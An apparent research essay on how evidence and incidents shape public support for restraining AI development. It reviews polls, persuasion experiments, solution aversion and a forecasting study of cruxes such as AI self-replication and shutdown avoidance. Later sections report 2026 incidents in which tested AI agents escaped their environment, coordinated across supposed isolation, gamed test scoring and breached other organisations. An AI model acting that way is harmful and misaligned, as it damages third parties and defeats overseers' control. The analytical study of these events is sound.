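The research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they listen to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes, and ended with six government measures. The measures included safety tests by the Department of Energy, a "kill switch" for emergencies and stronger export controls on AI chips.

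In the first round, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make those risks plausible. These warnings persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and they now found the catastrophic risks much more believable.

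Engagious does not report that support for the measures rose in the second round, as it should have if belief were the main influence on attitude. In both rounds, conservatives were wary of "more regulation" as an idea but more open to specific measures. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

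The firm gives no sample size or scores, so a modest rise in support could have gone unreported. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. If nearly everyone already supported the six measures, greater fear could not have raised support much. The measures are also mild, and a test of whether belief matters should include something that unworried people usually oppose, such as a long pause.

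### Controlled experiments on other harms from AI

Experiments with control groups provide stronger evidence, but most of them are about jobs and other everyday effects of AI. In May 2024, researchers divided about 3,000 American adults into three groups. One group read a mock news article about AI's dangers, another read one about its benefits, and the third read only a definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article about dangers worsened people's view of AI's effects by 0.80 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. It also clearly reduced their support for developing AI. The article about benefits improved people's view of AI's effects by 0.40 points but did not reduce support for regulation.

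Opinions of AI therefore changed several times as much as support for regulation did. People also seem able to become more hopeful about AI without wanting fewer rules. One weakness is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so the other groups may have ended up with more attentive people.

A shorter warning had a smaller effect. In an earlier experiment, some people read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Fifty-five percent of them supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who did not read it.

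*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested longer messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read one of three invented political statements about the economic effects of AI and automation, except for a control group that read none. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised this by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced statement raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

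The effects on specific policies were less clear. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies. Perhaps any political statement about AI makes people want the government to act. Each statement also promised policies to match its forecast, so the experiment has the same problem as Wilson's story, since participants could respond to the promise as well as to the forecast.

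Battiston and colleagues also measured whether people would act. About 43 percent of participants said they intended to sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3 percent signed when given the link. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by around 3 points. Stated support for restraint may similarly overstate how many people would act on it.

Battiston and colleagues found that the pessimistic and optimistic statements each had more effect on people who had started with the opposite view of the technology. People who are unworried about AI's economic effects are therefore not always the hardest to persuade. They may have heard fewer of the arguments against their view.

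Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Each of three groups read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions to arrive in either 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people slightly more worried about unemployment but did not noticeably change their support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

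This result is compatible with the idea that belief shapes attitude, because worry changed so little. If worry rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, support for limits on automation might rise by a twentieth, which would probably be too small to detect in a sample of 2,440. It is also unclear how credible people found the forecasts. Only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry by itself, and Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it easier to believe than warnings of imminent change.

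Existing public data may allow a test that concerns existential risk. In their experiments with news headlines, Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they supported AI governance policies and a petition for responsible AI development. The main text of their article reports only the ratings of AI's risks and benefits. The existential-risk headlines raised perceived risk, so another researcher could use the data to check whether policy support rose too.

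### The Cornell trial

Nicolas Bottan and Marcel Preuss of Cornell University have designed a trial that avoids some of these problems. They planned to survey 1,500 people in June 2026 (*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, 2026). The registry entry, last updated on 18 June, lists no results.

Each participant watches one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and the third, for the control group, is about the Coase theorem in economics. Bottan and Preuss then measure expectations about the labour market, support for redistribution and support for regulating AI. For a random half, the questions begin with a reminder to think about advances in AI. Near the end, another random half learn that AI may increase the returns to owning businesses and data centres, most of which belong to richer households, before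 answering questions about taxing wealth.

According to the registry, the videos explain how technology affects work rather than recommending a policy. This makes it easier to attribute a change in policy preferences to a change in beliefs. The two technology videos should push beliefs in opposite directions. If support for regulation also moves in opposite directions, merely thinking about technology can't explain the difference.

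The control video, which is about the Coase theorem, may be less neutral than it seems. According to the theorem, people can settle disputes over harm efficiently by bargaining under certain conditions, whoever the law favours. Economists often use it to argue that some problems don't require regulation, so the video might reduce support for regulating AI. Comparing the two technology videos with each other avoids this problem.

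The trial is about jobs, but researchers could adapt it to existential risk. One video could explain how AI systems have escaped controls, and another how controls have worked. Neither would mention a pause. Participants would then estimate the risk before saying what they thought of different forms of restraint.

### Whether expert agreement changes support for policy

According to the gateway belief model, learning that most scientists agree about a problem makes people more convinced of it and more worried about it, which then leads them to support policies to deal with it. The "gateway" is their belief about how many scientists agree.

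Psychologists developed the model in research on climate change. About 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but many people think scientists are more divided. In experiments, telling people the true figure usually corrects this mistake. It has a much smaller effect on their beliefs about the climate, and an even smaller or undetectable effect on which policies they support. Critics point out that these experiments randomise only the message about scientists, so the evidence for the model's later steps comes from mediation analysis.

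*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the model to AI. In two experiments, messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI that benefits society. This suggests that scientific consensus can influence attitudes to AI. But the messages made people more favourable to the technology, so the results are not evidence that a consensus about danger would make people want to restrain it. No published study appears to have tested the whole chain for existential risk from AI.

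Such a test would need an honest message about what experts agree on, which is hard to write because AI researchers' risk estimates differ widely. A campaigner could truthfully say that half of them put the risk at 10 percent or more, and an opponent could truthfully say that about half put it lower. People who hear both statements will probably conclude that the experts disagree, and under the model, they would then have no reason to change their minds.

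The evidence on expert warnings is mixed. In the AI Impacts poll, an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising risk estimates. In Wilson's pilot, the text about experts' worries produced the smallest average increase in support for regulation, though this could be due to chance. In Engagious's first round, warnings from men who run AI companies failed to persuade conservatives. Independent scientists might have done better, since listeners could suspect an executive of promoting his own product.

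### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy proposed for it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea in four studies, mostly about the environment. They suspected that Republicans doubted climate science partly because the best-known remedies for climate change involve more government regulation.

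Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes a study's main experiment, in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st century and then evaluated a policy to deal with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through innovative green technology, 55 percent did. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

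Liberals also showed this effect in an experiment about violent break-ins. Some participants read a proposal for looser gun laws, and others read one for tighter laws. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser laws.

These experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If half of the people in the climate experiment were Republicans, each of the two percentages comes from 30 to 47 people, and the true gap could be from about 10 to 55 points. The comparison also doesn't show whether the regulation made Republicans doubt the warming or the free-market policy made them accept it. Republicans may also have trusted the source of the temperature forecast more when the forecast came with a policy that one of their own politicians might propose.

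The formula for how large a risk would justify restraint treats the risk estimate (p) and the cost of restraint (C) as independent, but they are not independent if solution aversion applies to AI. A libertarian who dreads a powerful regulator puts C high, and solution aversion would also push his p down. He would say, and might sincerely believe, that he opposes a ban because superintelligence is science fiction, but evidence about AI's capabilities would not address his fear of the regulator. He might take the same evidence more seriously if it came with a remedy he could accept, such as making companies legally liable for the damage they cause.

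Asking someone who opposes a ban whether he would support one if he accepted a 20 percent risk would give an imperfect clue about why he opposes it. If he says yes, his doubts about the risk are probably an important reason. If he says no, changing his risk estimate is unlikely to be enough to change his position.

Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups distrusted regulation. This resembles solution aversion, but their distrust concerned only the remedy, and Engagious did not test whether the choice of remedy changed how much danger participants saw. Party loyalties may also affect views on AI differently from views on climate change. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, whose first study surveyed 400 people online, links conservatism to greater aversion to AI. Conservatives who dislike AI have a reason to believe it is dangerous, but those who also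 dislike regulation have a reason to doubt it. That may be why left and right differ so much less over AI than over climate change.

Researchers could easily adapt Campbell and Kay's design. All participants would read that the median AI researcher puts the existential risk at 10 percent. One group would then evaluate a permanent government ban, another would evaluate a privately funded prize for safety research, and a third would see no remedy. Participants would then give their own risk estimates. If opponents of regulation gave lower estimates in the ban group than in the group that saw no remedy, that would be good evidence of solution aversion. Researchers could also test the influence of party by attributing the same proposed pause to a Republican senator for half of the participants and to a Democratic senator for the other half.

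### When hope for benefits lowers the perceived risk

People also tend to judge a technology's risk as low when they judge its benefits as high, even though a powerful technology can easily bring both large benefits and large risks. Psychologists explain this by the affect heuristic, in which people rely on a general good or bad feeling about something instead of judging its risks and benefits separately. In experiments on technologies such as nuclear power, people who were told only about the benefits also came to see less risk.

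This could explain part of the link between hope for AI and opposition to a pause in the Rethink Priorities poll. Someone who expects AI to cure her illness has good reason to think a pause would be harmful. That expectation gives her no reason to think superintelligence would be easy to control, but her hope may make her believe that too. A campaigner who argues only about control would not address the source of her confidence. She might be more willing to reconsider if he first agreed that the cures were worth having and proposed a form of restraint that would not delay them.

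Working for an AI company could influence beliefs in the same way, since employees see the technology's benefits every day and depend on it for their income. That might help explain why so many AI workers in the Future of Life Institute's survey supported unrestricted development. But people optimistic about AI are more likely to apply for these jobs. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask applicants for their risk estimates before a company decides whom to hire, and again a year later. If those hired became less worried than equally qualified applicants who narrowly missed out, the job would be the likely cause.

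## Which forecasts and findings would change a sceptic's mind

Asking sceptics what would change their minds is more useful when they already know the case for the risk, have to put numbers on their answers, and have to defend those numbers to people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute has organised two long exercises of this kind.

### Eight weeks of argument

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists together with superforecasters, people who are unusually good at predicting events in many fields. It rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster, and neither group persuaded the other much.

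Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for the risk. The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, and *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025.

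The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. For eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum and in hour-long video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

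By the end of the study, the median sceptic's risk estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Much of that fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research now seemed more likely.

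Some sceptics raised their estimates of existential risk from AI. One went from 0.4 to 1.1 percent after considering how dangerous the transition from human to AI supremacy could be, and that AI might not care about people at all. Another went from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, partly after learning how worried some of AI's own developers were. But four sceptics lowered their estimates, so the group's estimate as a whole barely changed.

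Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the result, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the concerned group began its own list of best arguments with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position omitted this claim. Sceptics tended to think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The two groups may therefore have understood each other's separate points better than each other's starting assumptions.

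Sceptics are probably easier to persuade than the study suggests. The institute chose people whose estimates had stayed below 1 percent through a tournament designed to change them, so easily persuaded people were less likely to be included.

It also defined catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or at least a million years with fewer than a million people or less than a trillion dollars of yearly output. An AI that took permanent control but left most people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65 to 55 percent because they had decided that a takeover without extinction was more likely than they had thought.

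### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their risk estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which will have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and what their risk estimate would be if the answer were "yes".

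Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. The value of information measures how much one person can expect to learn from the answer. Call the catastrophe U and a "yes" to the question c. Then

VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U|not c), P(U)].

P(U) is the person's present risk estimate, and P(U|c) is their estimate if the answer is yes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new estimate q lies from an old one p:

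KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

with logarithms to base 10. The formula gives a high score to a question only if its answer is uncertain and would make a real difference. Using logarithms also makes a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent count for more than it would as a tenth of a percentage point, which matters when half the participants are close to zero.

Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will be 28 percent, and if it doesn't, 15.7 percent. The divergence is 0.00797 for a yes and 0.00267 for a no, so the value of information is

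0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

A question that revealed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217 for her. Her own question scores about 2 percent of that, which was enough to place it among the concerned group's best.

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. Their disagreement, D, is the divergence between their estimates taken in both directions and added together: D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a). Then

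VOD = D now − [P(c) × D if c + P(not c) × D if not c].

The two people usually disagree about P(c) as well, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A negative score means the answer would probably move their views further apart.

The question that did best by this measure was whether evaluators would find, by the end of 2030, that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael were the median pair:

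| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points | Disagreement (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael 31.5 percent, which combine to about 22.2 percent. The disagreement they can expect after 2030 is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. That is 5.35 percent less than now. Applied to the gap of 22.7 points, 5.35 percent is about 1.2 points. (A plain average of the two later gaps narrows it by 1.0.)

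Almost all of this narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried if evaluators find nothing. Blake, the sceptic, would hardly change their estimate either way. A positive finding would widen the gap, because it would alarm Yael much more than Blake. The best crux in the study is therefore mainly a question that could reassure concerned people.

### What each side would accept as evidence

Blake was less responsive than most sceptics. The median sceptic would multiply their risk estimate by ten if evaluators found these abilities, but gave that finding only a 1 percent chance. When the project began, the median risk estimate was 0.1 percent among sceptics and 25 percent among concerned participants. The table gives each group's median answers to six of the questions.

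| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI causes two disasters, the later one much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause human extinction by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
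| The median superforecaster's risk estimate reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

The sceptics would worry more if they saw AI cause disasters, swing an election on its own initiative, or seek power so blatantly that its developers had to shut it down. They also cared about lethal technology, because many thought even a hostile superintelligence would find it extremely difficult to kill every human. The concerned group cared most about whether researchers can align AI. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut that group's median estimate of the risk to 2 percent but leave the sceptics' unchanged.

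These answers fit the rest of what the sceptics believed. Their median forecast was a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88 percent. However, they doubted that such systems would have goals that require killing everyone, and they expected people to notice trouble early and respond. A campaigner who shows them another impressive demonstration of AI's intelligence is arguing for something they already accept.

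Several familiar signs of progress had no value to the median person in either group, including US economic growth above 4 percent a year and AI systems writing published review articles and popular apps by themselves. Peer-reviewed demonstrations that AI pursues instrumental goals also had no value to them. A sceptic with the alias Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show this, and expected that people would respond by not trusting AI to act independently. Sceptics gave a 70 percent chance that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of faultless code by 2030, but did not think this would affect the risk.

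People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. The organisers asked what it would mean for the risk if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070. Of the 22 participants, ten said this would increase the risk, eight said it would reduce it, and four said it would make no difference. Those who would be more worried saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI. Others reasoned that people could profit from AI on that scale only if they had it under control.

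Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was about the views of people like themselves. Sceptics would raise their estimates of the risk to 1 percent if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5 percent, and concerned participants would cut theirs to 6 percent if leading alignment researchers halved their own. Most sceptics would ignore the alignment researchers' estimates. Gus, one sceptic, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so a change in their views was not obviously a reason to change his.

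Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. This is sensible, but it could make a whole group slower to respond to evidence. If every superforecaster is waiting for the others to become worried, good evidence may have little effect until a few change their minds without waiting. After that, opinion could shift quickly.

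### How strong the evidence would have to be

The distance between the groups looks different in odds than in percentage points. An estimate of 0.12 percent corresponds to odds of about 1 to 832, and 20 percent to odds of 1 to 4. To get from one to the other, a sceptic has to multiply the odds by 832/4, or about 208. They would need evidence roughly 200 times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Smaller changes require less:

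| Sceptic's estimate rises from 0.12% to | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the catastrophe is coming |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 |
| 2% | 17 |
| 10% | 92 |
| 20% | 208 |

The replication finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, which multiplies the odds by about ten. Two independent findings of this strength would multiply the odds by 100 and raise an estimate of 0.12 percent to about 11 percent. A third would raise it past 50 percent, so agreement is possible if there are enough findings this bad.

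Real findings would rarely be independent, though. The same training flaw might lead one AI to evade shutdown in a test and another to cause a disaster, and someone who had learned about the flaw from the test would learn less from the disaster. The organisers did not ask participants how they would respond to several events together, so nobody knows how quickly the sceptics' estimates would rise.

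It would be inconsistent for a sceptic to expect to be persuaded. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance that their estimate will rise to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already amounts to 0.1 percent. If they thought evidence that would raise it that far was more likely to appear, they should raise their estimate now. Low scores for the sceptics' cruxes partly result from this arithmetic and don't show that the sceptics are stubborn.

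To allow for this, Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the scores using the sceptics' answers about how much each event would change their estimates, but the concerned group's view of how likely each event was. The replication question then rose from eighth to second place among the sceptics' cruxes, and its median score increased about 120-fold. If the concerned group is right about what AI will soon be able to do, many sceptics will change their estimates more than they expect.

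These answers are only people's predictions of their own future opinions, and some changed when people thought about them for longer. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 37 percent after two escalating AI disasters. When the organisers asked the concerned group to spend about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17 percent, below the group's initial estimate. Concerned participants also said that particular AI policies would not change their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates that spring because of the political response to AI.

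### The replication question in late 2026

The evaluator named in the question is METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, but a group with similar aims could also answer it. The evaluator has to conclude that, in realistic conditions, the most advanced AI can draw up workable plans for copying itself without direct human help, obtain the resources that it and its copies need, and resist attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment.

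By October 2026, AI systems had met part of this description. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers came close to acquiring resources without permission. Evaluators and safety researchers have also caught models undermining human control in limited ways. But the 2026 Singapore Consensus points out that these are only component abilities. An agent that gets into someone else's computer has not shown that it can copy itself there and keep running while engineers try to remove it. No evaluator appears to have concluded that a single system can do all three things, so the question remains open.

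Even with written criteria, it may be hard to settle whether an AI has met them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong found the criteria confusing, and pointed out that the most advanced models run on specialised hardware and servers, so meeting one version of the criteria would take the skills of a team of engineers. An AI could therefore be good at hacking and deception and still fail. The abilities could also appear one at a time in different systems, which would give sceptics no clear moment to change their minds.

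A sceptic with the alias James listed reasons in advance why a "yes" might not mean much. He said the AI might barely have the abilities, it might never use them in the wild or harm anyone, and the discovery would probably make people work harder on safeguards. Proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology have interpreted the incidents of 2026 similarly, as warnings that came while the agents were still easy to catch. Some concerned participants agreed with part of this. One with the alias Zoe said she would be slightly less worried if evaluations were good enough to reveal such behaviour by 2030.

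People who want to persuade sceptics with these findings should first ask the sceptics what result would change their minds, and how severe it would have to be. Otherwise a sceptic can decide after each incident that it wasn't enough, and someone already concerned about AI can treat every escape from a badly built test environment as proof of the danger.

### Forecasters who underestimated AI progress

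In 2022 the tournament's experts expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had radically underestimated AI's near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark achievements that later occurred.

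It seems that people who made this mistake should raise their risk estimates, by an amount that depends on how well the opposing view predicted the same achievements. If that view had given them a 30 percent chance, the results would favour it by about three to one, enough to raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12 to 0.37 percent. Since the experts also underestimated progress, the benchmarks are weaker evidence for the experts' risk estimates than the superforecasters' error alone suggests.

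The sceptics' answers in 2023 also suggest that most of them would change their estimates of existential risk from AI very little in response to benchmark results. They already expected very capable AI by 2100, so seeing it arrive sooner would mainly change their views on timing. Their median estimate would be 0.12 percent if AI solved one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics, compared with 0.10 percent if it didn't.

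Timing matters to some sceptics. The sceptics' median forecast for when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance of at least one severe outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being, over the next thousand years. The concerned group saw a 40 percent chance. James, a sceptic, said that his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If progress persuaded sceptics like him that the AI they expect in the 24th century would arrive in the 2040s, they would expect some of the later danger to come this century.

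A sceptic who mainly doubts that AI would want to kill everyone has much less reason to change their mind. To learn how many superforecasters are in each position, the institute could ask the tournament's participants for new risk estimates and compare the estimates of those who missed the benchmarks badly with those of participants who did better. The question about the median superforecaster's risk estimate assumes a survey of this kind in 2030. In 2023 the sceptics gave a one in twenty chance that the median would reach 5 percent.

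### Disagreement about causes

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement comes from differences in outlook that go beyond AI. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of predictions tend to fail, while concerned participants pointed to the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many less intelligent species. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it more extraordinary to claim that people could go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

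Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary discussed why the concerned group relied more on arguments with many steps. One suggested that the group had little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another agreed that this was probably the reason but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The second commenter added that if such an argument can't persuade clever people with a good record of prediction, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough.

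That reply would be stronger if the sceptics' record covered this kind of question. Most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions settled within two years, and nobody has shown that the skill extends to technology many decades ahead. The superforecasters' results on AI benchmarks are another reason for caution. But the concerned group has no proven record over such long periods either, so there is reason to be less confident in both groups' forecasts.

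*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reaches a partly similar conclusion by analysing arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. It uses several language models to break the arguments down into premises about definitions, facts, causes and moral values. Speakers disagreed about existential risk mainly because they held different premises about causes. Some thought a complex system's behaviour results from its design, while others expected behaviour to emerge that no designer intended. The paper finds no significant disagreement about moral values, and links the dispute to different views of how far human reason can foresee and manage such systems.

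The result helps explain why the forecasting sceptics asked for demonstrations. A person who thinks AI does what its designers build it to do has little reason to worry about unplanned goals. The most relevant evidence for such a person would be a system that developed a goal its makers had carefully tried to prevent, because misbehaviour caused by careless instructions would fit the sceptic's existing view.

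The agreement about values is less reassuring than it sounds, because podcast guests who all want to avoid a catastrophe can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for longer lives or faster growth. Richard Sutton, interviewed on a different podcast, does not think humanity's replacement by AI would be bad. Interviewers might find more moral disagreement if they asked what people would give up to reduce the risk.

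### What the forecasters' answers imply about restraint

Neither the tournament nor the adversarial collaboration measured attitudes to restraint. Participants said what would change their risk estimates, but nobody asked them whether a higher estimate would make them support a pause or a ban. Some sceptics might have supported one already. Gus wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another participant thought policy should be the same for a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as for a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high.

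One forecasting question bears on whether restraint would work. Participants were asked what they would think if an enforced international agreement paused research on AI capabilities for at least six months by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 9 percent with a pause and 21.75 percent without one. The sceptics' was 0.09 percent with a pause and 0.10 percent without one. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the concerned group expected a pause to remove about three fifths of the risk, and the sceptics about a tenth.

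These figures should not be taken entirely at face value, because most participants considered what a pause would reveal about the world. An enforced agreement might be a sign that governments had become competent at handling AI, or that something terrible had happened. Still, the two groups seem to have disagreed about the remedy as well as the danger. If a pause does a hundredth as much harm as a catastrophe and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile only when the risk is above 10 percent. A sceptic who reached 1 percent after a positive replication finding would still have good reason to oppose the pause.

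That sceptic might support a cheaper measure without any new evidence. If mandatory safety tests cost a ten-thousandth as much as a catastrophe and also removed a tenth of the risk, the threshold for supporting them would be 0.1 percent, slightly below the median sceptic's final estimate.

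## What real incidents have done to opinion

The sceptical forecasters of 2023 wanted to see AI misbehave before raising their risk estimates. AI did misbehave in the summer of 2026, though less seriously than they had specified. By September the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace, and most Americans were telling pollsters they worried about humanity's survival. The incidents may have caused the worry. But opinion had started to become more negative before the first incident, and few pollsters asked the same question both before and after it.

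### Four ways an event can change attitudes

An AI incident could increase support for restraint in at least four ways:

1. It raises people's risk estimates, because they had not expected AI to do such a thing.
2. It makes a risk they already accepted more vivid, so they think about it more often and give it a higher priority.
3. It makes restraint look feasible. If a company halts its own training after an incident, for example, people see that stopping is possible.
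4. It changes what politicians, company leaders and friends say, and people adopt the views of those they trust.

An incident can also reduce support for restraining AI development. Some people may be reassured to read that engineers caught the rogue agents. Others may read that the agents got past a leading company's controls and decide that no regulator could do better.

By making the risk from AI more vivid, an incident could turn many people into active supporters of restraint without changing what they believe about the risk. Many voters already expect extinction but don't treat AI as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent of all voters listed AI among their two most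 important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not list AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected it.

To find out how an incident works, researchers would have to interview people before and after it, and ask about more than their attitude to restraint:

| How the incident works | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| It raises risk estimates | The probability people give to a catastrophe | How much of the risk they expect a pause to remove |
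| It makes a known risk vivid | How highly they rank AI among political issues | The probability they give to a catastrophe |
| It makes restraint look feasible | Whether they expect a pause to happen and to work | The probability they give to a catastrophe |
| It changes what leaders say | The views of people who trust the leaders who spoke, once they have spoken | The views of people who have not heard those leaders |

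Interviewing the same people before and after an incident would help show who changed their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults about AI between 16 June and 19 July, and had already interviewed 1,241 of them in February and March. The summer round ended just as the first incident was becoming public, so another round with the same people could provide this comparison.

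A panel like this can also detect smaller changes than separate samples can. The margin of error for the summer round was about 3.5 percentage points. If the centre compared it with a new sample of similar size and design, the margin on the change would be 3.5 × √2, or about 4.9 points. If it instead re-interviewed the same people, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.7, the margin would be 3.5 × √(2 × 0.3), or about 2.7 points.

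### The incidents and what the public heard of them

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to OpenAI's August report, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, also published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

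On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Pointer notes that agents from major companies have also breached research institutions and several government agencies. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

Many people did not hear about the July break-in at the time, and most participants in Engagious' focus groups in July and August knew nothing of it. The warnings that followed in September reached far more people. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, in which 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. If opinion shifted in September, the companies'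 warnings are a more likely direct cause than the break-in, though the break-in may have been an indirect cause if it prompted the warnings.

### Polls from before and after July 2026

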